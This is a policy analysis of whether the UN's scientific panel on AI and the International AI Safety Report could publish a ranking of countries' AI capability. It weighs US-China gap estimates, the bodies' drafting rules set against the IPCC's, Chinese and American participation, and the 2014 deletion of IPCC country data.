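CAISI also belongs to one of the governments in the comparison. When its parent agency, NIST, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said it was clear "that American AI dominates". He credited President Trump's AI Action Plan and called the comparison one of "American vs. adversary AI". A UN panel that relied only on CAISI's scores would have trouble persuading Beijing, or many other governments, that it was impartial, even if the scores were accurate.

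The evaluators have also published results favorable to Chinese companies. CAISI (2025) found in November that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed the leading American models, but treated it as a sign of growing depth in China's industry. In the 2026 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. A country could be months behind on capability but ahead on price, and price may matter more to a hospital with a small budget.

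Both estimates of the lag leave out unreleased models. CAISI compared models by their public release, but companies finish them earlier and may use them internally for months. If American companies held a model back for six months and Chinese companies for two, a public lag of eight months would mean a real lag of twelve. The real lag could also be shorter than the public one, because a Chinese company might have a better model that it has not released or that CAISI has not tested. Closed models are harder to test because evaluators need access to the company's service, whereas they can run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's on their own machines.

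The May 2026 estimate is the newest from the American government with a clear published method. Both countries' companies have released stronger models since CAISI's tests, so the lag in December 2026 could be shorter or longer than eight months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in summer 2026, DW (2026) reported that China was lagging "by just a few months", but did not explain how the lag was measured.

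### What would meet a scientific standard

The UN Panel's job is to summarise evidence and record where experts disagree. A reasonable standard for a figure in its reports is that the method is public, independent sources broadly support the figure, and the likely error is smaller than the difference between countries that it describes.

The shares of notable models meet this standard if the Panel explains what they represent. Two versions of the database gave nearly the same result, and the difference between 55% and 33% is much larger than a few double-counted models could produce. The heading should make clear that the figures describe one organisation's selection of models, not their quality.

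The compute figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are measured well enough only as shares of the systems that researchers could find in March 2025. They are too uncertain as estimates of shares of world compute. The Panel also gave the order of the countries, which is better supported than the shares. American and Chinese researchers, using quite different methods, now both put the United States first, although one group finds a lead of 5 to 1 and the other 1.3 to 1.

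A panel could also rank the top two countries by capability, provided it dates the ranking. In spring 2026, CAISI and Stanford HAI both placed the best public American model ahead of the best Chinese one. Even in DeepSeek's own tests, its model only matched American models that were two months old. The sources disagree more about the past. Stanford HAI writes that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while CAISI's chart shows a steady American lead. A panel could state the current order with moderate confidence and report the disagreement about earlier periods.

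South Korea is third by number of notable models, but neither CAISI's tests nor Stanford HAI's comparison of the two leading countries shows whether South Korea's best model is better than France's or Canada's. Ranking ten or twenty countries would require a common test for all of them.

No single figure for the gap between the United States and China meets the standard. The 2.7% figure depends on an arbitrary scale, and the estimate in months varies fourfold depending on the tests used. A range would be defensible, such as "two to eight months behind in April 2026, depending on the tests", with both sources named, though it would already have been three months old when the *Preliminary Report* came out.

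## Whether a ranking could pass the drafting process

Even a well-supported estimate, such as a gap of two to eight months between the best American and Chinese models, appears in a report only if the people who control the text agree to include it. In both AI bodies, the experts control the text and no government has a vote. Journalists and diplomats often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve every line of the IPCC's summary.

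### How the Safety Report's writers settle the text

Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads head the team that writes the Safety Report. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

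The decision then returns to the writers. Bengio and colleagues write that they jointly had "full discretion" over the content and used reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". They do not explain what happens if Bengio and the lead writers disagree, but as chair he has ultimate responsibility for the report, so presumably he decides.

Governments comment mainly through their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who give "technical feedback only". This rule is hard to enforce because an adviser who dislikes a comparison that embarrasses a government can usually find a technical objection to it, and comparisons of AI models are open to many. The writers can reject weak objections but have to take sound ones seriously, whatever the motive.

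### How the UN Panel's members settle theirs

The General Assembly left the UN Panel to write most of its own procedures. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, attributes this to a disagreement between governments. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution.

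The members therefore had to invent a method while writing their first report. Bengio described it to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The 40 members divided into seven working groups by subject, and every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. All 40 members met online every week.

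Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI settled the structure of their report during three days in Madrid in April. They also set up an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to take urgent decisions. The two co-chairs ran more than 60 online meetings of the Panel. Three staff members from United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administration. The report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but does not define their role.

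In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse, and that if anyone refused, the report would state the disagreement at the end. No member refused. Bengio told the diplomats that "no one can actually veto" what most of the members think.

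It is less clear how much agreement a sentence needs, and the members have not published a number. Bengio spoke of a "sufficient majority". In their report, the members claim "a broad consensus" but do not expect anyone to endorse every point. Ressa also described a requirement of broad scientific agreement in The National, but at the launch she called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. If 30 members supported a sentence and ten opposed it, it would probably pass Bengio's test but would fail the one Ressa described at the launch.

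Before the members began work, UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) suggested that geopolitical tensions could make consensus difficult. Amandeep Singh Gill replied that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War. Ressa later said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members had agreed across them with remarkable ease on most issues. But the members had not tried to agree on which nation was ahead, so their success on deepfakes and children's rights is only weak evidence that they could agree on a ranking.

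### How governments approve an IPCC summary

In the IPCC, governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate authors. Scientists write the chapters and revise them after comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates then meet the authors and negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line, but they accept the much longer chapters as a whole.

The delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence until the others change or drop it. This isn't a formal veto, because the IPCC's rules allow a report to go ahead with a government's differing view on record, but delegates want unanimous agreement, which gives each of them something close to one. The authors have some protection because the summary has to stay consistent with the chapters. A government can therefore get an accurate sentence removed much more easily than it can get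 an inaccurate one added.

Bengio treats this procedure as a warning. At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, a journalist asked him whether a panel that makes no recommendations would repeat the early failures of climate science. He replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who saw that wrangling had advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart.

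One advantage of government approval, which he did not mention, is that a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. If the American and Chinese delegations had both accepted an estimate of the gap between their countries' models, negotiators could use it as a starting point, whereas either side can dismiss an estimate from 40 independent experts.

The procedure is also slow. Oweke says an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and one by its biodiversity counterpart takes three, and adds that the politics of climate change have made approval harder. An AI body could work faster, but even a year of review would be too long for an estimate expressed in months.

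### One sentence in three procedures

Suppose an author uses CAISI's estimate to write, "The best Chinese models trail the best US models by eight months." The table shows who could affect the sentence under each procedure. The last column covers a hypothetical AI body with the IPCC's rules.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel | AI body with IPCC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could propose the sentence? | Any of the writers | Any member, probably in the working group on AI science | The authors, if governments had agreed to cover the subject |
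| Who could comment on it? | Outside experts, governments' nominees, companies, civil society | All the members, and outside experts if the members consult them | Outside experts and governments |
| Who could delete it? | The writers and the chair | The members together | The authors, or governments at the approval meeting |
| What could one determined opponent do? | Send a critical comment | Refuse to sign off and have the dissent printed | Block consensus on the summary |

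#### In the Safety Report

A chapter lead might cut a sentence ranking countries before any government's nominee reads it, because the 2026 edition is about emerging risks and the comparison could seem irrelevant. The sentence would be most likely to be kept in the section on open-weight models, where the time it takes those behind to catch up affects how soon a dangerous capability could become freely available.

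The number would probably change next. One of the writers works at Epoch AI and another at Stanford, which both supply data for such comparisons. Either writer could ask to replace the single figure with the range of two to eight months and its date, which would be less definite but more accurate.

The nominee from China could then object that the eight-month figure comes from an American government agency. That is a legitimate technical point, and the writers could address it by naming the source. The list of reviewers includes people at American AI companies but none at Chinese ones. These reviewers could also comment on the sentence, but neither they nor the nominee could remove it.

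The writers could still remove a ranking themselves if they worried that China would stop nominating an adviser, or that a dispute over one number would distract readers from the chapters on risk. They might also consider what the British government, which commissioned the report, would prefer, though it has no formal power over the content either.

#### In the UN Panel

Members of other working groups could object to the same sentence as soon as they saw the draft. If the argument continued, the editorial group might drop the sentence to save time. The members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half, and it had to be ready for the Global Dialogue.

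The rule against vetoes limits an individual member's power at the final reading but does not remove it. Members sign off on the whole text, so someone who objected to one sentence could threaten to refuse the entire report. A printed dissent by a Chinese or American member would probably attract more attention than most of the findings. The other members could keep the sentence despite the threat, but they might reasonably decide that a single comparison was not worth the risk.

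The procedure also puts some pressure on members who have no objection. The report lists all 40 members with their countries, and any refusal would appear in print, so a government can see when its own national accepted a sentence it dislikes. The members have promised not to take instructions from governments, but some may face consequences for keeping that promise. The disclaimer that nobody need endorse every point protects them a little.

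Members' employers also have interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Ressa told the General Assembly that members disclose conflicts of interest throughout their work, and that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can see its documents. She did not mention a rule keeping company employees out of discussions of their employer's models.

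A full ranking would be harder to agree on than this sentence, which concerns the home countries of only four members, two Chinese and two American. The 40 members come from 37 countries, so if every country were ranked, each member would help decide their own country's position.

#### Under the IPCC's rules

Governments might rule out the comparison by leaving it out of the outline. If they allowed it, the authors would probably bring the more careful version, with a range and a date, to the approval meeting. China's delegate could ask why the summary relied on an American agency. The American delegate might object as well, perhaps because a gap of only two months would undermine the case for export controls. The authors might then offer "months rather than years", and if that failed, "a small number of countries lead the development of frontier AI".

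All of these versions are accurate, so the authors could not defend the number by arguing that the weaker wording was false. But they could keep it in the underlying chapter, where fewer people would read it. Something similar happened in 2014 to figures that grouped countries by income, which governments removed from an IPCC summary.

The weakest version closely resembles what the UN Panel's members wrote about concentration when no government was involved. A bland sentence is therefore poor evidence that a government softened it, since scientists can choose the same wording out of caution, lack of time or a wish to agree.

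The council that Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN Panel would have fallen between these arrangements. Its 40 governments would have needed 27 votes to change the sentence, so China and the United States could not have removed it without support from many other governments.

### Disagreement in print

Experts can publish a disagreement either by reporting that researchers in the field disagree or by dissenting individually from the report.

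Both AI bodies report disagreements among experts. The Safety Report's interim edition of May 2024 said that experts disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and about the likelihood of extreme outcomes, such as losing control of it. The UN Panel's members wrote that some experts link recent election incidents to AI while others dispute the link.

The members' treatment of economic forecasts is an even closer model for a sentence about the gap. They cite conservative estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, intermediate estimates that it will raise output by 5% to 7% over the same period, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold. They only had to agree that each forecast was worth reporting, not which was right. An estimate of the gap as "two to eight months, depending on the tests" would cover a much narrower range. A lack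 of consensus on one number therefore does not by itself explain why the *Preliminary Report* has no estimate of the gap.

Dissent by a contributor is rarer. The *Preliminary Report* contains none, but its 40 members did not necessarily agree with every line. When Bengio explained why nobody had refused to sign off, he added, "So we managed to negotiate", so some objections probably led to changes in the text before the final reading. A disclaimer in the Safety Report separates the content from the views of the chair and of any individual writer or adviser, so people can contribute without accepting all of it.

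### Requests from governments and restraint by the authors

The UN Panel's co-chairs have to listen to governments. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* notes that one purpose of their sessions with the General Assembly is "to hear views". At the session on 19 June, twelve days before publication, delegates had not yet received the text. South Korea's representative asked for the report before the Global Dialogue, saying the co-chairs had shared only "the skeletons".

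Several governments said at the session what they wanted, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia expected a "politically neutral" text that kept to non-military uses of AI. India asked for strict adherence to the mandate and for as much attention to opportunities as to risks. South Korea wanted a clear picture of where AI development stands, which a comparison of countries could help provide. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether there would be concrete recommendations. Bengio said there would not, so the co-chairs were willing to refuse a request from the largest bloc in the room.

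The members may also leave out country comparisons without anyone asking them to. At the launch, a journalist from the *Economic Times* of India asked where India stood on infrastructure, testing and talent. Bengio replied that the report was global and did not look at a particular country, but added that India was in a privileged position among countries of the global South because of its size and its large pool of talent. He therefore made a rough comparison aloud, although the report did not include one.

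His description of the report is not quite right, because the report gives separate figures for the United States and China, and Ressa recited them at the same briefing. Members evidently thought it acceptable to name those two countries. But Ressa, explaining why the report makes no policy recommendations, also praised it as "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". An author with that aim might also hesitate to write that Beijing's companies were behind, and the sentence could be left out without anyone objecting to it.

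### What the unpublished drafts could show

After it finishes a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. Anyone can look up whether a sentence appeared in an earlier draft, who criticised it and how the authors responded. The approval meeting is less open, although the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent reporting service, publishes summaries of the arguments.

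Neither AI body appears to publish its drafts or review comments. Bengio and colleagues list the people and organisations that reviewed the Safety Report, but not their comments. The UN Panel restricts access to its documents, which Ressa presented as a protection against interference.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell why neither body has printed an estimate of the gap. Perhaps nobody proposed one, or someone did and colleagues thought the evidence too weak, or the writers agreed with the estimate but cut it to avoid a quarrel. The first two explanations are plausible for the *Preliminary Report* because its figures run only through May 2026, the month CAISI published its estimate. No public evidence shows that a government had a comparison removed from either body's text, but a private request would leave no public trace.

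Publishing every comment under its author's name could make this problem worse. A UN Panel member who criticised or defended a claim about their own country's companies would have to expect the government and the companies to read the comment. The members could instead publish comments without names, or only those from outside organisations. Bengio told the General Assembly that they are already considering a way to consult experts and others beyond the Panel. The members write their own working methods, so they could probably publish the results of this consultation without a new resolution from governments.

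## Chinese and American participation

Neither AI body publishes its drafts, so anyone who suspects Chinese or American influence on the text has to rely on the lists of contributors. Experts from both countries worked on every full edition of the Safety Report and on the UN Panel's first report. China's government has supported both bodies throughout, while the US government dropped out of the Safety Report before the February 2026 edition and voted against the UN Panel's members nine days after that edition appeared.

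### Chinese experts in the Safety Report

China and the United States have had seats on the Expert Advisory Panel from the start. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced the panel before the interim report of May 2024. TechRound reported at the time that China had nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. Zeng was China's nominee again for the January 2025 edition, and the British government still listed him as one of Bengio's advisers in July 2025. He has probably held the role throughout, though the 2026 edition lists only the nominating countries, including China, and not their nominees.

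Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Both advised on the two full editions and the two Key Updates.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, helped write both full editions but neither Key Update. The writers of the January 2025 edition also included Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the 2026 edition, Ng was the only one of 33 writers at an organisation in China, while nine were at American universities.

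The 2025 edition lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, none of them a Chinese developer. OpenAI appears only in the 2026 list. Neither edition explains these changes, so Zhipu may have declined or the secretariat may not have asked. None of the companies behind the Chinese systems in the 2026 edition's table of examples reviewed the draft.

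### When the American government left

In January 2025, the American nominee was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. By 4 July, almost six months into Donald Trump's second term, the British list named Abby Warren instead, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. The list has at least one obvious mistake, giving South Korea's adviser the job title of Nigeria's, but the new name suggests that the department had replaced Khan rather than let the seat lapse.

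The second Key Update, in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still counted representatives from 30 countries in November 2025. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counted 29. The country lists in the two full editions show that only the United States left and no country joined.

The American government therefore probably left between late November 2025 and early February 2026. It may have left earlier if the secretariat simply copied the number 30 from one update to the next. Bengio's account supports a late date, since he said American officials gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not explain why.

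Vice President JD Vance had shown signs of impatience with AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). But the US government kept a nominee for months afterward, so the speech alone is a poor explanation for the timing of its decision on the Safety Report. In January 2026 it also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so the decision may have had more to do with international commitments in general than with the report's content.

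The practical loss is small. Besides commenting on drafts, nominees are supposed to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the British list. The US government now has no official with that job, but many American experts still take part. Besides the nine writers, seven of the 24 senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues work at American universities, and several American AI companies reviewed the draft.

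### How the UN chose its 40 members

Governments choose the Safety Report's advisers, but candidates for the UN Panel applied as individuals. Applications for the unpaid posts were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended about one in 65 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those he recommended as a single list.

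Governments could nominate candidates, but the resolution guaranteed nominations only "due consideration". It also barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or the same employer.

The two Chinese members come from industry and applied research. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since 2023. Haitao Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and the UN describes him as a link between technical research, policymaking and industry.

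Both Americans are academics, and neither works for a company that builds frontier models. Vipin Kumar, of the University of Minnesota, uses AI for scientific discovery. Martha Palmer, of the University of Colorado Boulder, is a linguist and computer scientist who studies how to represent the meaning of sentences.

All 40 members serve "in their personal capacity", speaking for themselves and not for a government or an employer. Guterres told reporters that they would be independent of any government, according to CTV News. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Candidates also had to commit to taking a real part in the meetings, drafting and reviewing while protecting their scientific independence.

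The resolution does not require members to give up their jobs or stay out of discussions that touch on their interests. Wang can therefore run a Chinese research institute and help assess Chinese AI, just as a Meta employee can help assess American AI. Disclosure lets colleagues discount what a member says about their employer.

The limit of two members per nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 11 of the 40 members have a post at an American university or an American-owned company, not counting New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. Nine of those 11 are not American, including a Senegalese and a Latvian scientist at Princeton, which has therefore reached the limit for a single employer. Only Wang and Song work at Chinese institutions. The two countries have the same number of members by nationality,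 but the United States has more than five times as many by workplace.

The Chinese and American members of the UN Panel are also different people from those who work on the Safety Report. Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Ng are not on the UN Panel. Several experts from other countries have worked on both, including Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. "Chinese participation" therefore does not refer to one group of people with the same influence over both texts.

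### The vote on the appointments

The American government had an earlier chance to object, when the General Assembly created the UN Panel without a vote in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a summary of that meeting, mentions no American objection. That day, the American delegate demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against that text, so it was evidently willing to object alone, but it did not do so over the UN Panel.

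Less than six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia.

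Ukraine abstained. Its delegate supported the UN Panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his senior post at a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the whole list of members, including Kumar and Palmer.

### Washington's case

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her speech more fully, including her statement that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

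Her other reasons were that the American government would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence in order to spread "controlled surveillance societies", and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. It preferred to work with like-minded countries.

The American worry has some basis in the resolution, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) describes itself as neither a regulator nor an enforcement body. The UN Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. A finding in a scientific report could become a premise of those talks, so a government that expects to dislike the outcome has a reason to object at the scientific stage.

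The charge of authoritarian influence is harder to support from the list of members. Of the 40 members, two are Chinese, one is Russian, and one, Hoda Heidari, is Iranian but teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The complaint about selection is better founded. The UN published its criteria and named the bodies that reviewed the candidates, but it does not appear to have published how they scored anyone, so outsiders cannot tell why these members were chosen over more than 2,500 others. The British delegate voted in favour but asked for more openness about how the members would write reports and handle disagreement.

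The American case is not about rankings. Lovelace called the United States the world leader in AI in the same speech, but an official table that agreed with her would not have met any of her objections, because she denied that the UN had any business governing AI.

The American government still sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, to the Global Dialogue in July, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). She spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. By then the government was also building the alternative that Lovelace had mentioned. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June. At the same summit, 34 other countries signed an American statement supporting a pro-growth approach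 to AI.

### Beijing's case

Chinese officials regularly describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI, arguing that AI affects every country and only the UN gives every country a seat. After the February vote, the Chinese delegate asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the computers, skills and data to use AI and develop their own. The delegate also wanted the members' methods and reports to reflect the experience of countries in different regions and at different stages of development.

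China often makes this case together with the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. When the General Assembly created the UN Panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group and China. He said that the benefits of AI depend on fair international rules, and listed sovereignty, equity and transparency as the principles. He added that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but was not giving up on capacity-building.

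Many governments also prioritize capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank it first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Fudan University makes the Chinese argument at greater length in its commentary on the *Preliminary Report*. It says that a UN assessment lets countries without much computing power or expertise join the discussion on the same evidence as everyone else, and that Wang and Song's participation made the assessment more complete from the global South's point of view. It asks for more attention to shared public computing power and to the export controls affecting the chip supply chain. The second request particularly suits China because China is the main target of American controls.

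The Chinese government has other reasons to favor the UN. Developing countries have most of the votes there, and many of these countries are potential users of Chinese open-weight models. These interests don't make the argument for capacity-building wrong, but they mean the government can support the UN Panel without caring much about science.

China's support also has limits. Neither China nor the United States is among the donors that Fudan University lists from the *Preliminary Report*, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to set it up. Tanner and colleagues see this as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing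 AI.

The Chinese government has said less in public about the Safety Report and shows its support mainly by continuing to nominate an adviser. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a partial explanation in its analysis of CnAISDA, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It finds that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and want common international standards, and that they may be influencing China's leaders. It also warns that China, like other countries, may have limited motivation to deal with such risks.

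### Did Chinese participation soften the text?

Chinese experts, or the wish to keep them involved, may have led the writers to say less about how far China trails the United States. If so, the text should be blunter about the gap in publications where Chinese experts were fewer or had less power. The table compares the publications. It counts contributors by workplace, includes Hong Kong, and omits the 2024 interim report.

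| Publication | Contributors at Chinese institutions | American government | Countries compared as builders of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominee, two senior advisers, two writers, one company | Took part | Four-page section, reportedly with the American share of notable models |
| Key Updates, autumn 2025 | Two senior advisers, probably the nominee | Probably took part | No comparison |
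| Safety Report, February 2026 | Nominee, two senior advisers, one writer | Declined to sign | A passing remark that most frontier development is in the United States |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Two of the 40 members | Opposed the body | American and Chinese shares of models and compute |

The edition of the Safety Report with the most Chinese contributors discussed countries the most, and the Key Updates, which had the fewest, did not compare them at all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese participation discouraged such comparisons. Wang and Song had more power than any Chinese contributor to the Safety Report, because every member of the UN Panel had to approve or reject the finished text. Neither rejected it, though it puts the United States' share of compute at five times China's.

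Chinese experts did not block that statement, which is good evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which they block any statement that puts China behind.

Wang and Song might still have accepted the figures on compute, which anyone could look up, while discouraging a sentence about the quality of Chinese models or the gap in months between Chinese and American ones. American members might also have had doubts about such a sentence. The table's four rows cannot settle this, because the publications also differ in scope, length, writers and available data. The number of contributors is also only a rough guide to influence, since one adviser with a good technical objection can change a draft more than a dozen who approve it without comment.

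It is also unclear what Beijing would consider a softer text. Fudan University's summary repeats the American figures for compute and notable models but leaves out the Chinese ones. A large American lead supports the argument that AI is too concentrated and that other countries need help. A small lead would be better for China's prestige and might help it argue that export controls have failed. A text showing either a wide or a narrow gap would therefore not prove that China got the wording it wanted.

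Locating TSMC in "East Asia" is the wording most likely to reflect Chinese sensitivities, but the UN's usual caution about Taiwan is enough to explain it. The phrase is also unrelated to China's standing in AI.

Chinese participation might instead have added praise for Chinese models. The UN Panel's members praise the Qwen models, which come from Alibaba, whose cloud business Wang founded. Fudan University mentions the reference to Chinese open models with some pride. But few experts would dispute the judgement on Qwen, so the panel would probably have included it without Wang.

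In the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, and that the gap had shortened. Many of the best open-weight models were Chinese, so this comes close to saying how far China was behind, and they included it although Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. It is hard to tell from the wording whether they were deliberately avoiding naming China or thinking only about safeguards.

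### Did American absence change the text?

The order of events is the clearest evidence here. The biggest change between the two full editions was the loss of the sections on the research divide and market concentration. The 2026 edition was planned from February to July 2025, according to a note in its list of contributors. The British list still included an American nominee on 4 July. The Key Updates that autumn already had no comparison of countries, when Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 nominating countries.

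The narrower scope therefore seems to have come before the American exit, so the American absence probably did not cause it. This reasoning would fail if the writers settled the contents long after planning ended, but the Key Updates suggest they did not.

American officials could have asked for a narrower report while they were still taking part. The cuts to bias and the environment might have pleased the Trump administration. But the writers kept loss of control and biological weapons at the centre, and someone impatient with "hand-wringing about safety" is unlikely to have requested that. Bengio says only that the change followed "extensive consultation", and no public document shows who asked for what.

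The American government's decision not to sign could still have affected individual sentences, because it left the writers free to ignore the American feedback they had received on earlier versions. If they had felt freer to criticise American policy, export controls would have been an obvious target, but they did not name the government that imposes them. An American official would also have had little reason to object to their passing remark about where most frontier development takes place.

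No such comparison is possible for the UN Panel, because the American government opposed it before its members first met and there is no earlier edition. American evidence, including Stanford's model counts, still shaped the text, so if the American government wanted its country's lead on record, it got that without supporting the Panel.

American opposition may matter more for the UN Panel's access to information that is not public. Tanner and colleagues note that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The results would help anyone estimating the real gap between the two countries. An American government that supported the Panel might share summaries of some results, though security concerns would limit how much. China has not obviously done more. In July 2026 the Chinese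 state institute CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing models, but the invitation did not itself provide any test results.

The next report, due in May 2027, will be a better test of the suspicion about China than of the one about the United States. The members' terms run until February 2029, so the same two Chinese and two American experts will work on it unless someone resigns. If the report ranks the two countries or estimates the gap between them, that will show that having Chinese members was not enough to keep such a statement out. If it does neither, it will add little evidence, because the membership will be the same.

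## What happens when international bodies rank countries, and when they do not

If the UN Panel ranks countries in its May 2027 report, it will follow other international bodies that have compared the countries they serve. In 2014 governments removed figures on groups of countries from a climate summary, and in 2021 the World Bank abandoned its best-known ranking after a scandal over changed data. But two UN bodies still regularly rank the United States and China on development and technology.

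### The figures that governments cut

In April 2014, IPCC delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the panel's report on limiting climate change. The draft listed emissions by nation and grouped countries by income. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reported that several governments objected, even though the dispute did not concern a ranking. David Victor, an international relations professor who had helped write the report, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors.

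Rich countries had contributed the most to warming since the industrial revolution and still emitted the most per person. But in the previous decade their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. A negotiator could use the historical and per-person figures to argue that rich countries should make most of the cuts, and the recent trend to argue that countries such as China and Brazil had to make cuts too.

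Governments were due to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, explains that each side disliked the material that added to its own obligations. Some governments also thought the income groups were too broad, because energy policy and other factors also affect emissions. The delegates could not agree and time was short, so they cut the material.

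The dispute does not seem to have been about the measurements. The deleted material stayed in the full report, and Victor told Howard that almost none of the 38,000 comments on earlier drafts had given any sign of the coming dispute. Reviewers had apparently treated the figures as ordinary statistics, and the objections came when diplomats had to approve them.

Three groups of IPCC authors then argued about the episode in the journal *Science*. Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the income groups in "Getting serious about categorizing countries" and argued that removing all the country data had also hidden useful information, such as how trade affects emissions. Victor complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust. He wanted a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but could not imagine governments agreeing to one.

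Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, thought that insulating the summary further from governments would make it less relevant to policy. In their view, the approval process gives governments a sense of ownership and distinguishes the IPCC's work from other technical reports. They wanted scientists and officials to discuss such choices more and earlier. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because governments with the power to approve a text will use it to keep out whatever is inconvenient.

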